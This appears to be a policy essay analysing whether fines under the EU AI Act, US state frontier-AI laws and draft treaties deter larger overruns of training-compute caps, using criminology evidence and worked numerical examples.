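Open Philanthropy also reanalysed *Does Three Strikes deter?* (2007), in which Helland and Tabarrok compared Californians with two strikes to others who had faced two serious charges but received only one strike. Police arrested the two-strike group about 15% less often per year, even though another felony would bring them roughly four times as long in prison. In the reanalysis, almost all of the difference came from drug crimes, and arrests for the major crimes in the FBI's statistics were only 0.3% lower. The two-strike group also had fewer earlier arrests, so the groups weren't quite alike to begin with.

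These data show no clear shift to worse crimes. Arrests for violent crime as a whole hardly differed between the groups. Arrests for murder were several times more common among people with two strikes, as Marvell and Moody would predict, but murder is so rare that Open Philanthropy warns against concluding much from the difference.

Laws that add prison time for using a gun test marginal deterrence more directly, because they raise the penalty for the more dangerous version of a crime. *Estimating the deterrent effect of incarceration using sentencing enhancements* (Abrams, 2012) used data from about 500 US police jurisdictions between 1965 and 2002. It found that gun robberies were about 18% lower three years after a state introduced such a law, while gun assaults barely changed. When Open Philanthropy expanded the data to cover 80% of the population and treated gaps in the police records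 differently, the result for robberies became unstable, and some versions of the analysis suggested that the laws increased them.

Finland is another discouraging case. It doubled the ordinary maximum sentence for drunk driving to four years in 1950, and in 1957 raised the maximum to eight years for drivers who caused a fatal accident. Accidents and deaths did not obviously fall. Ross, whose 1982 book *Deterring the Drinking Driver* surveys such laws, thought that severity matters less when punishment is unlikely. Britain's experience supports him, since deaths and serious injuries dropped after a new drink-driving law in 1967, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few years, probably because drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone.

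Open Philanthropy found little convincing evidence that longer or more frequent prison sentences in the United States now deter crime overall. This finding is mostly about absolute deterrence, and about prison rather than fines. But if offenders hardly consider an extra ten years in prison when deciding whether to commit a crime, they may not consider it when deciding how serious a crime to commit.

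### From drivers and robbers to AI developers

Some of the reasons for these weak responses don't apply to a large AI company. A robber decides quickly, often without knowing the law, and the added years in prison may be a decade away. A developer plans a training run months ahead, estimates its compute before it starts, and can ask lawyers what the penalty would be for each size of overrun. When Traxler and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 German drivers in 2013, the drivers still expected fines closer to those from before the 2009 increase than to the current ones. A company's legal department would know about a new penalty schedule before it took effect.

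Developers are therefore likely to respond to steps in a penalty schedule more precisely than drivers do. If the fine for exceeding a compute cap jumped at a tenfold overrun, a developer could plan a run of 9.9 times the cap. Uncertainty about which computation the law counts might make this response less precise, as inaccurate speedometers do for drivers, but a developer can leave a margin below the step.

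A smooth schedule would remove the steps, but steps are easier for drivers to remember. Traxler and colleagues estimate that a smooth schedule matching the harm from speeding would be better only if it caused no more than 12% of drivers to stop paying attention to the penalties. Inattention is less likely to be a problem with compute thresholds, because they apply to a few companies with lawyers who can keep track of a formula.

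Better planning also makes it easier to avoid punishment. Marvell and Moody point out that offenders can be expected to spend more on escaping conviction as penalties rise. A developer facing an additional $1 billion for a hundredfold overrun has reason to spend up to that much concealing the run or fighting the case, and has far more means to do so than a burglar. If this spending works, the expected penalty will rise more slowly than the one written in the rules.

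The lack of response from the fastest drivers is more worrying, since a developer considering a hundredfold overrun may resemble them. Such a developer may have the most to gain from breaking the rule, or be the most confident of escaping detection. The comparison is inexact because the German fines never exceeded €623.50, which a driver in a great hurry may be willing to pay. A compute fine could grow with the developer's gains, but this would deter only a developer who expects to pay it.

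The size of the effects on drivers doesn't carry over to AI companies. A drop of a quarter in fast driving is an average over a very large number of vehicles. If only five companies can afford to exceed the compute cap a hundredfold, the outcome depends on what each of them decides, and one that disregards the penalties could do most of the harm the cap was meant to prevent. We can't predict from studies of drivers whether any company will ignore the penalties.

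Companies that exceed measured limits on truck weight, emissions or fishing catches are a closer comparison for AI developers than individual criminals are. Traxler and colleagues relate their work to a 2012 study by Sallee and Slemrod of how carmakers respond to taxes that change in steps with fuel economy. Like AI developers, carmakers plan their products well in advance and know where the steps are. But a tax on a car's official fuel rating is almost certain to be collected, whereas a developer may hope to escape a fine.

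The evidence from kidnapping and three-strikes laws applies more to what a developer does to hide an overrun than to the size of the overrun. Doubling a training run does nothing to conceal the offence, as killing a witness can, and probably makes it easier to find. False compute records and skipped safety tests are closer parallels to killing a witness. If the overrun already carries the maximum penalty, these further offences add nothing to the punishment, and the developer is in the position of More's robber, who would hang for theft whether or not he killed his victim.

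## How a fixed maximum fine makes a huge overrun as cheap as a slight one

A penalty ceiling is the largest penalty the law allows for a breach, whatever its size. The ceiling removes marginal deterrence only among breaches that already draw the maximum. If the ceiling is $600 million and the fine for a twofold overrun of a compute cap is $200 million, a regulator can still impose a larger fine for a tenfold overrun. The ceiling's effect therefore depends on how large an overrun must be to draw the maximum fine.

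Even a fine that economists would consider ideal eventually levels off as the harm grows. Polinsky and Shavell describe enforcement that catches breaches of every size with the same probability, as when a tax auditor might notice any error in a return. The best fine is then the harm divided by that probability, up to the most the offender can pay. A company with $10 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being caught would owe twice the harm it caused, until the harm reached $5 billion and the fine reached $10 billion. Beyond that point, only better detection can increase deterrence. A legal maximum below the value of the company's assets makes the fine level off at a smaller harm.

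### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, and the law limits fines to 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Regulators detect and fine half of all overruns, whatever their size. After paying for the computing, the developer gains $1 billion from each tenfold increase in the overrun:

g(x) = $1 billion × log₁₀(x)

The logarithm is 0 at the cap and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, so it is 2 at a hundred times the cap. Doubling the compute raises it by about 0.301, so a twofold overrun is worth about $301 million.

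Suppose the odds of detection are even. If every overrun draws the maximum fine of $600 million, the expected penalty is always $300 million. A graded fine of $2 billion per tenfold overrun would instead add $1 billion to the expected penalty at each step, just matching the gain. The last column of the table shows the effect of keeping the $600 million ceiling on the graded fine. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

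| Overrun | Gain | Fine needed to cancel the gain | Net result, flat $600m fine | Net result, graded fine with $600m ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | 41 | 83 | −259 | 0 |
| 2 times | 301 | 602 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 2,000 | +700 | +700 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 4,000 | +1,700 | +1,700 |

The flat fine stops slight overruns but leaves the largest overrun as the best choice. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a run at 1.1 times the cap exceeds it by 10^24 FLOP, at an expected cost of $300 million. A run at 100 times the cap exceeds it by 990 times as much for the same expected cost, or about $300,000 for each 10^24 FLOP over the cap.

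Grading the fine doesn't help, because the fine reaches the ceiling at a twofold overrun. It keeps pace with the gain up to that point, but beyond it the developer faces the same penalties as before. Grading also weakens deterrence against slight overruns, since a developer who would have lost $259 million on one now breaks even, and it adds no deterrence against the largest ones. A legislature that wants a graded schedule therefore has to raise the ceiling as well.

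The overrun at which a matching fine reaches the ceiling is

x* = 10^(pM/G)

where p is the probability of a fine, M is the ceiling and G is the gain per tenfold overrun. Because these quantities are in the exponent, each further tenfold step requires another $2 billion on the ceiling. Matching the gain all the way to a hundredfold overrun would take a ceiling of $4 billion, or 20% of the developer's turnover. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough. If regulators caught every overrun, the fine would still reach the $600 million ceiling at about four times the cap, and a hundredfold run would still net $1.4 billion.

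### Ceilings based on turnover

The 3% in the example comes from the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the fine below that cap depends partly on the gravity of the infringement. Other laws set the cap at a fixed sum. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the maximum under California's SB 53 as $1 million. If that were the cap in the example, the graded fine would reach it at an overrun of about 0.1%.

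A maximum fine set as a percentage of turnover follows a company's potential gain more closely than a fixed sum does. A larger company can sell a better model to more customers, so it probably gains more from breaking a cap. If every company gained 5% of its turnover per tenfold overrun, as the developer in the example does, a 3% ceiling would take effect at a twofold overrun for all of them. A fixed sum would matter less to a company as it grew.

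But a cap based on turnover rises with the size of the company, not the breach. The $20 billion developer owes at most $600 million whether its overrun is twofold or a hundredfold, and a company ten times as large owes at most $6 billion. The larger company could therefore pay ten times as much for a slight breach as the smaller company would for a huge one.

The maximum fine is weakest against a new company with little revenue and a lot of investors' money. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 million, 3% is only $3 million, so the €15 million figure would apply. If the company stood to gain $1 billion per tenfold overrun, its gain would exceed a $15 million maximum once it went about 3.5% over the compute cap.

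Turnover can also change faster than lawmakers anticipate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Three per cent of those figures is $30 million, $270 million and $1.95 billion. But the EU uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so for a company that triples its turnover every year, a ceiling of 3% is only 1% of the current year's turnover. The ceiling also depends on how a company counts revenue. When customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own share, while Anthropic counts the full price. If regulators accepted both methods, the same sale would raise Anthropic's ceiling by more.

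Revenue from an illegal model could raise its developer's maximum fine, which weakly links the fine to the breach. If the maximum is 3% of turnover and the chance of detection is 50%, each extra dollar of turnover adds at most 1.5 cents to the expected fine. The increase would outweigh the developer's profit on that dollar only if the profit were less than 1.5 cents.

### What counts as one violation

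A maximum fine usually applies to each violation, so the total a developer can be fined depends on what legally counts as one violation. Suppose the compute cap is 10^25 FLOP, the maximum fine is $600 million per violation, and the developer's cluster performs 10^25 FLOP a day. The table shows how many violations the developer commits by training one model in a single run.

| Unit of violation | Twofold overrun | Hundredfold overrun | Hundredfold overrun on a cluster ten times as fast |
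|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day above the cap | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| 10^25 FLOP above the cap | 1 | 99 | 99 |

The same ceiling can make a large overrun cost a developer little or ruin it, depending on what the law counts as a violation. The maximum fine for the hundredfold overrun is $600 million if the law counts runs, and $59.4 billion if it counts each 10^25 FLOP above the cap.

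Fining developers per training run also encourages them to rearrange their work. A developer would pay ten fines for ten tenfold overruns but only one for a single hundredfold overrun, which gives it a reason to combine runs. It might instead divide the work into pieces that are each too small to break the rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that developers could get around limits built into individual chips in this way, by splitting a large training run into many smaller ones. A law that adds up all the compute used to make a model would close this gap. But if the law also imposed one fine per model, a developer could be fined ten times for ten lightly fine-tuned versions of an illegal model, even though they took little more compute than one version.

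A daily fine rises with the size of the overrun as long as the developer's computing speed stays the same. A developer with ten times as many chips can finish the same run in a tenth of the time and pay about a tenth of the fine. Daily fines would favour the companies with the largest clusters, which are also the most able to exceed a cap a hundredfold.

Days make more sense as a unit when the law limits computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute limits. Their outright caps on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also cap processing speed, at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster running at twice the permitted speed exceeds the limit by the same factor after an hour as after a year, so the penalty must also depend on how long the breach lasts. The choice of cap matters as much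 as the unit. A training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would be 500 times the lowest training cap but only half the highest.

Charging for each FLOP above the cap is closest to Polinsky and Shavell's fine per gallon of pollution. Suppose the developer in the example owed $200 million for every 10^25 FLOP above the cap, with no ceiling. Each additional 10^25 FLOP would add $100 million to the expected fine but bring a smaller gain than the last. The developer would do best to stop at about 4.3 times the cap, for a net gain of about $304 million. A hundredfold overrun would lose it $7.9 billion. But if the fine for the whole run were capped at $600 million, it would stop rising at four times the compute cap, and the hundredfold overrun would again net $1.7 billion.

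### How the gain grows with compute

The worked example assumes that each tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount. The best support for this is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale, each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by a roughly constant amount. The paper's average estimate implies a rise of about 0.39 units per tenfold increase, compared with 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That estimate comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the newest family gained noticeably less from extra compute than the other two.

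Ho and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold overrun lets a developer reach a capability about 15 months before algorithmic progress would make it possible within the cap, and a hundredfold overrun about 31 months before. Each tenfold increase adds the same lead time, which is a plausible reason for the gain to rise in equal steps. But the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost no reduction to fiftyfold a year.

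The same improvement looks much steeper when measured by the length of task a model can complete. Ho and colleagues found that this "time horizon", expressed as the time a human would need, rises exponentially with their capability score. Together, their two estimates imply that ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also argue that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, because both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Their model includes the algorithms that developers discover by using more compute, so it may overstate what one oversized training run would achieve.

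Other measures flatten out as compute grows. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that for frontier models, which it defines as those above 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points on the MMLU-Pro test. Each tenfold step adds about 28% as much as the one before. Part of this slowdown comes from the test, since no model can score above 100%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise fits S-shaped curves to test scores, but it finds that the best performance developers can get from a model after further training rises consistently with compute.

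*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes a stronger case for diminishing returns. It compares the largest models with one trained on a fixed budget of $1,000. The largest models' advantage in prediction error grows at first and then shrinks, because extra compute helps them less and less while cheaper hardware and better algorithms help everyone. If a cap works the same way, the advantage of exceeding it will eventually decline. But a small difference in prediction error could still be worth a lot of money.

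### From capability to money

A developer's gain depends on what people will pay for the extra capability, and the evidence on this is less consistent. In the experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), translators earned 16.1% more per minute for every tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model they worked with. In a later experiment published under the same title, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no AI. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but this could easily be due to chance.

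Merali also found that the quality of the models' own work rose with compute, by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase. The quality of work people did with the models' help didn't rise, because people made the strongest models' output worse. A larger model may therefore be worth much more to a developer that can sell it as a replacement for workers than to one that sells it as an assistant. The experiment used a chat interface with limited access to tools, so it may understate what newer models are worth.

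The gain looks much steeper when measured by company revenue. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, says in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's computing power grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 while its annualised revenue grew tenfold. She attributes the revenue growth to compute, but revenue also pays for compute. Her computing figure includes the computers that serve customers as well as those that train models, and a company raising money for data centres has a reason to credit compute for its revenue.

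The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relates revenue to capability instead. In August 2026 it reported that the leading AI company's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Comparing that pace with the recent pace on Ho and colleagues' scale implies that a tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly 8 points to the index, which would more than triple revenue. The AI Futures Project warns that this relationship omits other causes of revenue growth, such as the share of compute that serves customers. Some of the growth also comes from people gradually adopting existing models.

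The gain from an overrun may also come in jumps. You and Bye suggest that revenue surged when ChatGPT launched and again when coding agents became good enough for wide use in late 2025. A developer just below such a jump would gain a lot from a modest overrun, but perhaps little more from a larger one unless it reached the next jump.

All these revenue figures come from AI models that companies sell openly. A developer hiding an illegal run might not be able to sell the resulting model, but could use it for research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but more capable systems also speed up research. Progress through the first half of the model's capability scale takes about 15 months, and progress through the second half takes about three. These numbers follow from the model's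 assumptions and aren't measurements, but they show how the last part of an overrun could be worth the most even when compute has diminishing returns.

### When the conclusion fails

The next table applies the $300 million expected penalty to six patterns of gain. The first is from the worked example, the second uses the slowdown estimated for MMLU-Pro, and the other four are invented. Five of the six have the same $1 billion gain at a tenfold overrun, to make them easier to compare. The figures are net results in millions of dollars.

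| How the gain grows | 1.1 times | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount per tenfold step | −259 | +1 | +700 | +1,700 | 100 times |
| Each step adds 28% of the last | −229 | +142 | +700 | +979 | 100 times |
| Each step adds three times the last | −277 | −104 | +700 | +3,700 | 100 times |
| One jump of $1bn at fivefold | −300 | −300 | +700 | +700 | 10 or 100 times |
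| Costs outgrow earnings after tenfold | −250 | +50 | +700 | +100 | 10 times |
| Levels off at $250m in total | −287 | −220 | −120 | −69 | No breach |

Diminishing returns alone don't change the conclusion, since the hundredfold overrun is still the best choice in the second row. The conclusion fails when the gain stops growing or starts to fall. In the fourth row, a developer has no reason to go beyond fivefold, and even a slight additional cost would keep it from doing so. In the fifth, the cost of chips and electricity limits the overrun even without a legal penalty. In the last row, a flat fine is enough because no breach is worth $300 million.

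The result depends more on the total gain than on the shape of the curve. In the first three rows, a fine that matched the gain would reach the $600 million ceiling at 2.0, 1.6 and 2.7 times the cap. For the largest developers, an estimated gain of $1 billion per tenfold overrun may also be too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, and 3% of $40 billion is $1.2 billion. If the AI Futures Project's relationship held, ten times the training compute would add more than $90 billion to that revenue. If even $10 billion of this were profit, a matching fine would reach the ceiling at an overrun of 15%.

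## What current laws and draft agreements charge for a larger breach

No compute cap appears to be in force, so existing fines punish developers for neglecting the duties that apply above a threshold, not for crossing the threshold itself. The penalty clauses are still relevant to caps because a legislature that adopted a cap might well copy them.

The EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to determine which models their duties cover, but none of their penalty clauses ties the size of the fine to how much compute was used.

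### The EU AI Act

Article 101 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules for these models
- withholds information or supplies false information
- fails to take a measure the Commission has requested
- denies access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine is the same for all four: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The European Commission's text of the article requires officials setting a fine below that maximum to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with proportionality and any commitments the provider has made.

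*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or denying access. The official text contains no such reduction. The figures may have come from the lowest tier of Article 99, which sets the same amounts for other breaches of the Act.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets different maximum fines for different types of breach. INNOQ's *Article 99* lists them as 7% of turnover or €35 million for a prohibited practice, 3% or €15 million for breaking other obligations, and 1% or €7.5 million for supplying false information. A company that has already broken an ordinary obligation therefore still has a reason to avoid the prohibited practices. But the tiers give it no reason to limit the size of a given type of breach, because the maximum for a prohibited practice is the same whether it harms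 a hundred people or a million. A compute law built this way could set a higher maximum fine for an unauthorised run than for a late notification, but the same maximum for a twofold overrun as for a hundredfold one.

A low ceiling on fines for information failures would also make it cheaper to obstruct an investigation. Suppose a provider has skipped a required risk assessment and the Commission asks for the documents. If refusing could cost at most 1% of turnover, the provider might prefer that to handing over proof of a breach that could cost 3%. Article 101 removes this advantage by applying the same ceiling to both. But if the original breach already draws the maximum fine, lying to investigators adds nothing to the penalty unless the Commission can fine the lie separately.

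Article 101 limits the fine to 3% of turnover when the Commission finds that a provider has committed one of the listed failures, but it does not specify whether several failures share one ceiling or have one each. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion that neglected its duties for three models, the maximum fine would be $600 million with a shared ceiling and $1.8 billion with separate ones. In either case, the maximum is no higher for a very large model than for a slightly smaller one.

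Duration is the easiest to measure of the factors that officials must consider. Basing fines on it gives a provider a reason to end a breach early, which is a form of marginal deterrence over time. But it can also rank breaches in the wrong order. One provider might neglect its duties for two years with a model just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, while another neglects them for two months with a model of 10^27 FLOP. If officials considered only duration, the provider of the smaller model would receive the larger fine.

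The Commission could correct this when it assesses gravity, because it could reasonably treat a much larger model as a sign of a graver infringement. But Article 101 doesn't require it to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets procedural deadlines, rules on access to files and a right to reply, but it contains no method for calculating a fine.

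The regulation lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider before opening formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, which could cost the provider more than the maximum fine. The Commission needs only preliminary grounds for finding an infringement, but the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

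Such an order, like the deletion of an illegal model, costs the developer more when the model is worth more, and the law does not cap the loss. However, the Commission can act only where it sees an urgent risk, so it could not act on a huge breach that looked harmless. The developer could also keep selling the model outside the EU or using it for its own research.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. But Article 101 caps the fine for ignoring that request at 3% of turnover, the same as for every other failure. If the model earned the company more than that, the company could gain by keeping it on sale, at least until the Commission fined it again or found another way to stop it.

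The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so a developer might also try to hide a breach until that time runs out. If the breach continues, the five years begin only when it ends. Investigative steps, such as a request for documents, restart the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. If failing to notify the Commission counts as continuing conduct, as seems likely, a developer can be fined for an undeclared model for as long as the duty to declare it lasts.

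### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act share one design. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois was the third state to adopt it. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and avoid false statements about the risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly independent audit.

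The California, New York and Illinois laws all let the penalty depend on the severity of the violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same maximums.

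New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement, with a separate daily penalty. The table compares all these rules with the EU's.

| Rule | Ceiling | Unit | What raises the penalty | Effect of compute on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Infringement, but unclear how to count several | Nature, gravity and duration | Only if officials treat it as part of gravity |
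| California SB 53 | $1m | Violation | Severity | Only if a court treats it as part of severity |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m | Violation | Severity and earlier violations | As in California |
| Illinois Act | $1m, then $3m | Violation | Severity and earlier violations | As in California |
| Disclosure rules, New York and Illinois | $1,000 a day | Day without a correct filing | Time | None |

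New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty for a later violation, so the maximum depends on the developer's record, not the size of the breach. A company that publishes no safety plan for a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, owes at most $1 million for a first violation. A company that fails for a second time to publish a required document could owe $3 million, even if its model is barely over the threshold.

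Counting each violation separately does raise the maximum fine for a broader failure. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan, release a report with each new model and, by default, send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months. A developer that released one model and did none of this for a year would omit six documents, and if a court counted each omission as a violation, the maximum fine would be $6 million. But the number of documents depends on how many models the developer releases and how much time passes, so a model trained with 10^28 FLOP requires no more of them than one just above 10^26.

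These amounts are also far smaller than the EU's. The developer with a turnover of $20 billion would have to commit 600 violations at the maximum penalty in California, or about 200 in New York, to owe as much as a single EU fine of 3% of its turnover.

SB 53 requires every developer of a model above 10^26 operations to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A new company with $400 million in revenue and several billion from investors could train a model a hundred times over the threshold, ignore these duties and owe nothing under that clause. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), New York originally used compute to define the large developers its law covers and switched to revenue in 2026. The change brought New York into line with California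 but further weakened the link between the amount of compute and who can be fined.

Both states had considered higher penalties. An analysis by the California Legislature lists among the bill's amendments a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original law, in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The cuts reduced the largest possible difference in penalty between a trivial violation and a grave one by 90%. Even the earlier maximums would have done little to deter larger breaches of a compute cap. In the worked example, where the gain is $1 billion per tenfold overrun, a graded fine would reach a $10 million ceiling at an overrun of about 1.2%.

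The original section of New York's law let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The amended section provides only for a civil penalty, although the attorney general may have similar powers under other laws. Losing the injunction may matter more than the reduction in fines, because an order to stop using a model, like the EU's interim measures, could cost its developer far more than $1 million.

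### Training without a filing

Of these laws, the disclosure rules in New York and Illinois come closest to a ban on training. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) requires the statement to name the company, its main owners and its contacts, and requires the company to pay a share of the cost of running the disclosure system. The rules require registration but do not cap compute, because the developer needs no one's permission. Neither state's section provides for officials to reject a developer because its model is too large.

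A developer that trains without filing owes $1,000 a day until it files, plus any unpaid charges. The penalty for a full year would be $365,000 in each state. The daily amount is the same for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations as for one trained with a hundred times as many.

The daily penalty is reasonable for failing to file a simple form, but it would do almost nothing to deter training without a permit. If a legislature replaced the disclosure statement with a permit that officials could refuse and kept the same penalty, a developer could train for a hundred days without permission and owe $100,000. Lawmakers who turn a threshold into a cap therefore need to change the penalty clause, even if they can keep most of the definitions.

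### Draft international agreements

Outright caps are easier to find in treaty proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and commit its members to negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a more detailed draft from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to modify a model that existed when the agreement took effect. The drafters explain that many such models are already openly available,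 so governments can't stop their use but can still prevent large changes to them.

The draft agreement's fine-tuning limit counts only the new computation, at least for older models. Adding 5 × 10^23 FLOP to an existing model of 5 × 10^26 would be a fivefold overrun. The state laws instead add the later work to the original training run, so the same model would be at about five times their 10^26 threshold before any fine-tuning. Both methods give a similar figure here, but doubling the fine-tuning would double the overrun under the draft agreement and barely change it under the state laws. A penalty that rose with the overrun would therefore discourage heavier fine-tuning only under the draft's method.

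The draft's low limits strengthen the case for graduated penalties in one respect. Its drafters estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in around a week. A small research group could cross that line without much money or ambition, while a run as large as the estimate for Grok 4 would use 50,000 times as much compute as the limit. A single fixed fine can't suit both cases, because one large enough for the biggest AI companies to notice would bankrupt the research group, and officials might hesitate to impose it.

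Monitoring some runs and prohibiting larger ones makes the rules stricter as compute increases, but the penalties may not increase too. Once a developer has broken the 10^23 FLOP limit on modifying older models, the lighter rule below that limit no longer matters to them. Their incentive to stop there depends on whether a 10^25 FLOP modification carries a heavier penalty than one of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

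The drafters would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training it. The same problem would affect the capability thresholds Amodei prefers, at least for a rule meant to stop a training run before it starts.

Treaties bind governments and usually leave each government to punish the companies in its territory, so penalties can differ between members. One member might fine a hundredfold overrun heavily while another fined every breach the same amount. A company with data centres in both countries could then choose the second for its largest run. The members could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum penalty for each size of overrun. A cap in national law, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, largely avoids the problem for companies that can't easily move.

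If a government itself exceeded the cap, a schedule of fines would be of little use. The other members would probably have to rely on trade sanctions or diplomatic pressure and decide case by case how much to apply. They might respond more strongly to a larger overrun, but a government planning one couldn't be sure they would.

### Can officials do the grading?

A defender of current laws could object that officials already grade penalties, since the Commission must consider the gravity of a breach and American courts must consider its severity. No sensible regulator would fine a company 3% of its turnover for exceeding a limit by 1% through an accounting error. The flat fine in the worked example would then poorly describe how these laws work, and a developer could expect to pay more for a worse breach even without a written schedule.

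This is a good objection when the maximum fine is high compared with the company's gain from the breach. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion. Much of that turnover comes from advertising and other business that doesn't depend on a single AI model, so the maximum could be well above what Alphabet would gain from one oversized run. Officials would then have room to fine a hundredfold overrun more than a twofold one. They would have less room with a company that sells only AI, since its turnover is smaller and its gain from a better model may be just as large.

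Officials can also consider facts that a FLOP count leaves out, such as whether a breach was deliberate, whether the developer hid it and how dangerous the model turned out to be. Their judgement is harder to exploit than a formula, because a developer can plan a run that stops just below a step in a schedule of fines but can't know exactly how large a breach officials would consider "grave".

Officials' discretion over whether to impose a fine can add to marginal deterrence even when the size of the fine hardly varies. The AI Office has said it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, according to Wilson Sonsini, and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. If slight breaches usually end in a discussion and serious ones in a fine, the probability of a fine rises with the size of the breach.

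However, a developer chooses the size of a training run before officials make any of these decisions, so it can respond only to what it expects them to decide. Wilson Sonsini considers it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use its powers. The office has had them only since 2 August 2026, and most providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. A developer with no idea how much weight the Commission gives to compute would expect about the same fine for a twofold overrun as for a hundredfold one, even if officials would in fact have graded the fines carefully.

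Experience with other EU laws may help developers guess how much more a worse violation would cost, but only slowly. Christoph regards the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as the closest precedent. The largest platforms had to comply from August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that they still made platforms take the law more seriously, which is plausible. But without fines, other companies can't tell from these cases how much penalties rise with the severity of a violation. The AI Office also has few staff for its task, so it may take years to decide enough cases for developers to see a pattern.

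When the Commission does fine a provider, the amount may not closely match the size of the breach. The Commission must take a provider's commitments into account, so a company that cooperates after a large breach could pay less than one that resists after a small breach. Rewarding cooperation helps officials uncover the facts and limit the damage, but it also weakens the link between compute and the fine, especially if a developer can plan to break the rule first and cooperate later. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine, which makes the final amount even harder to predict.

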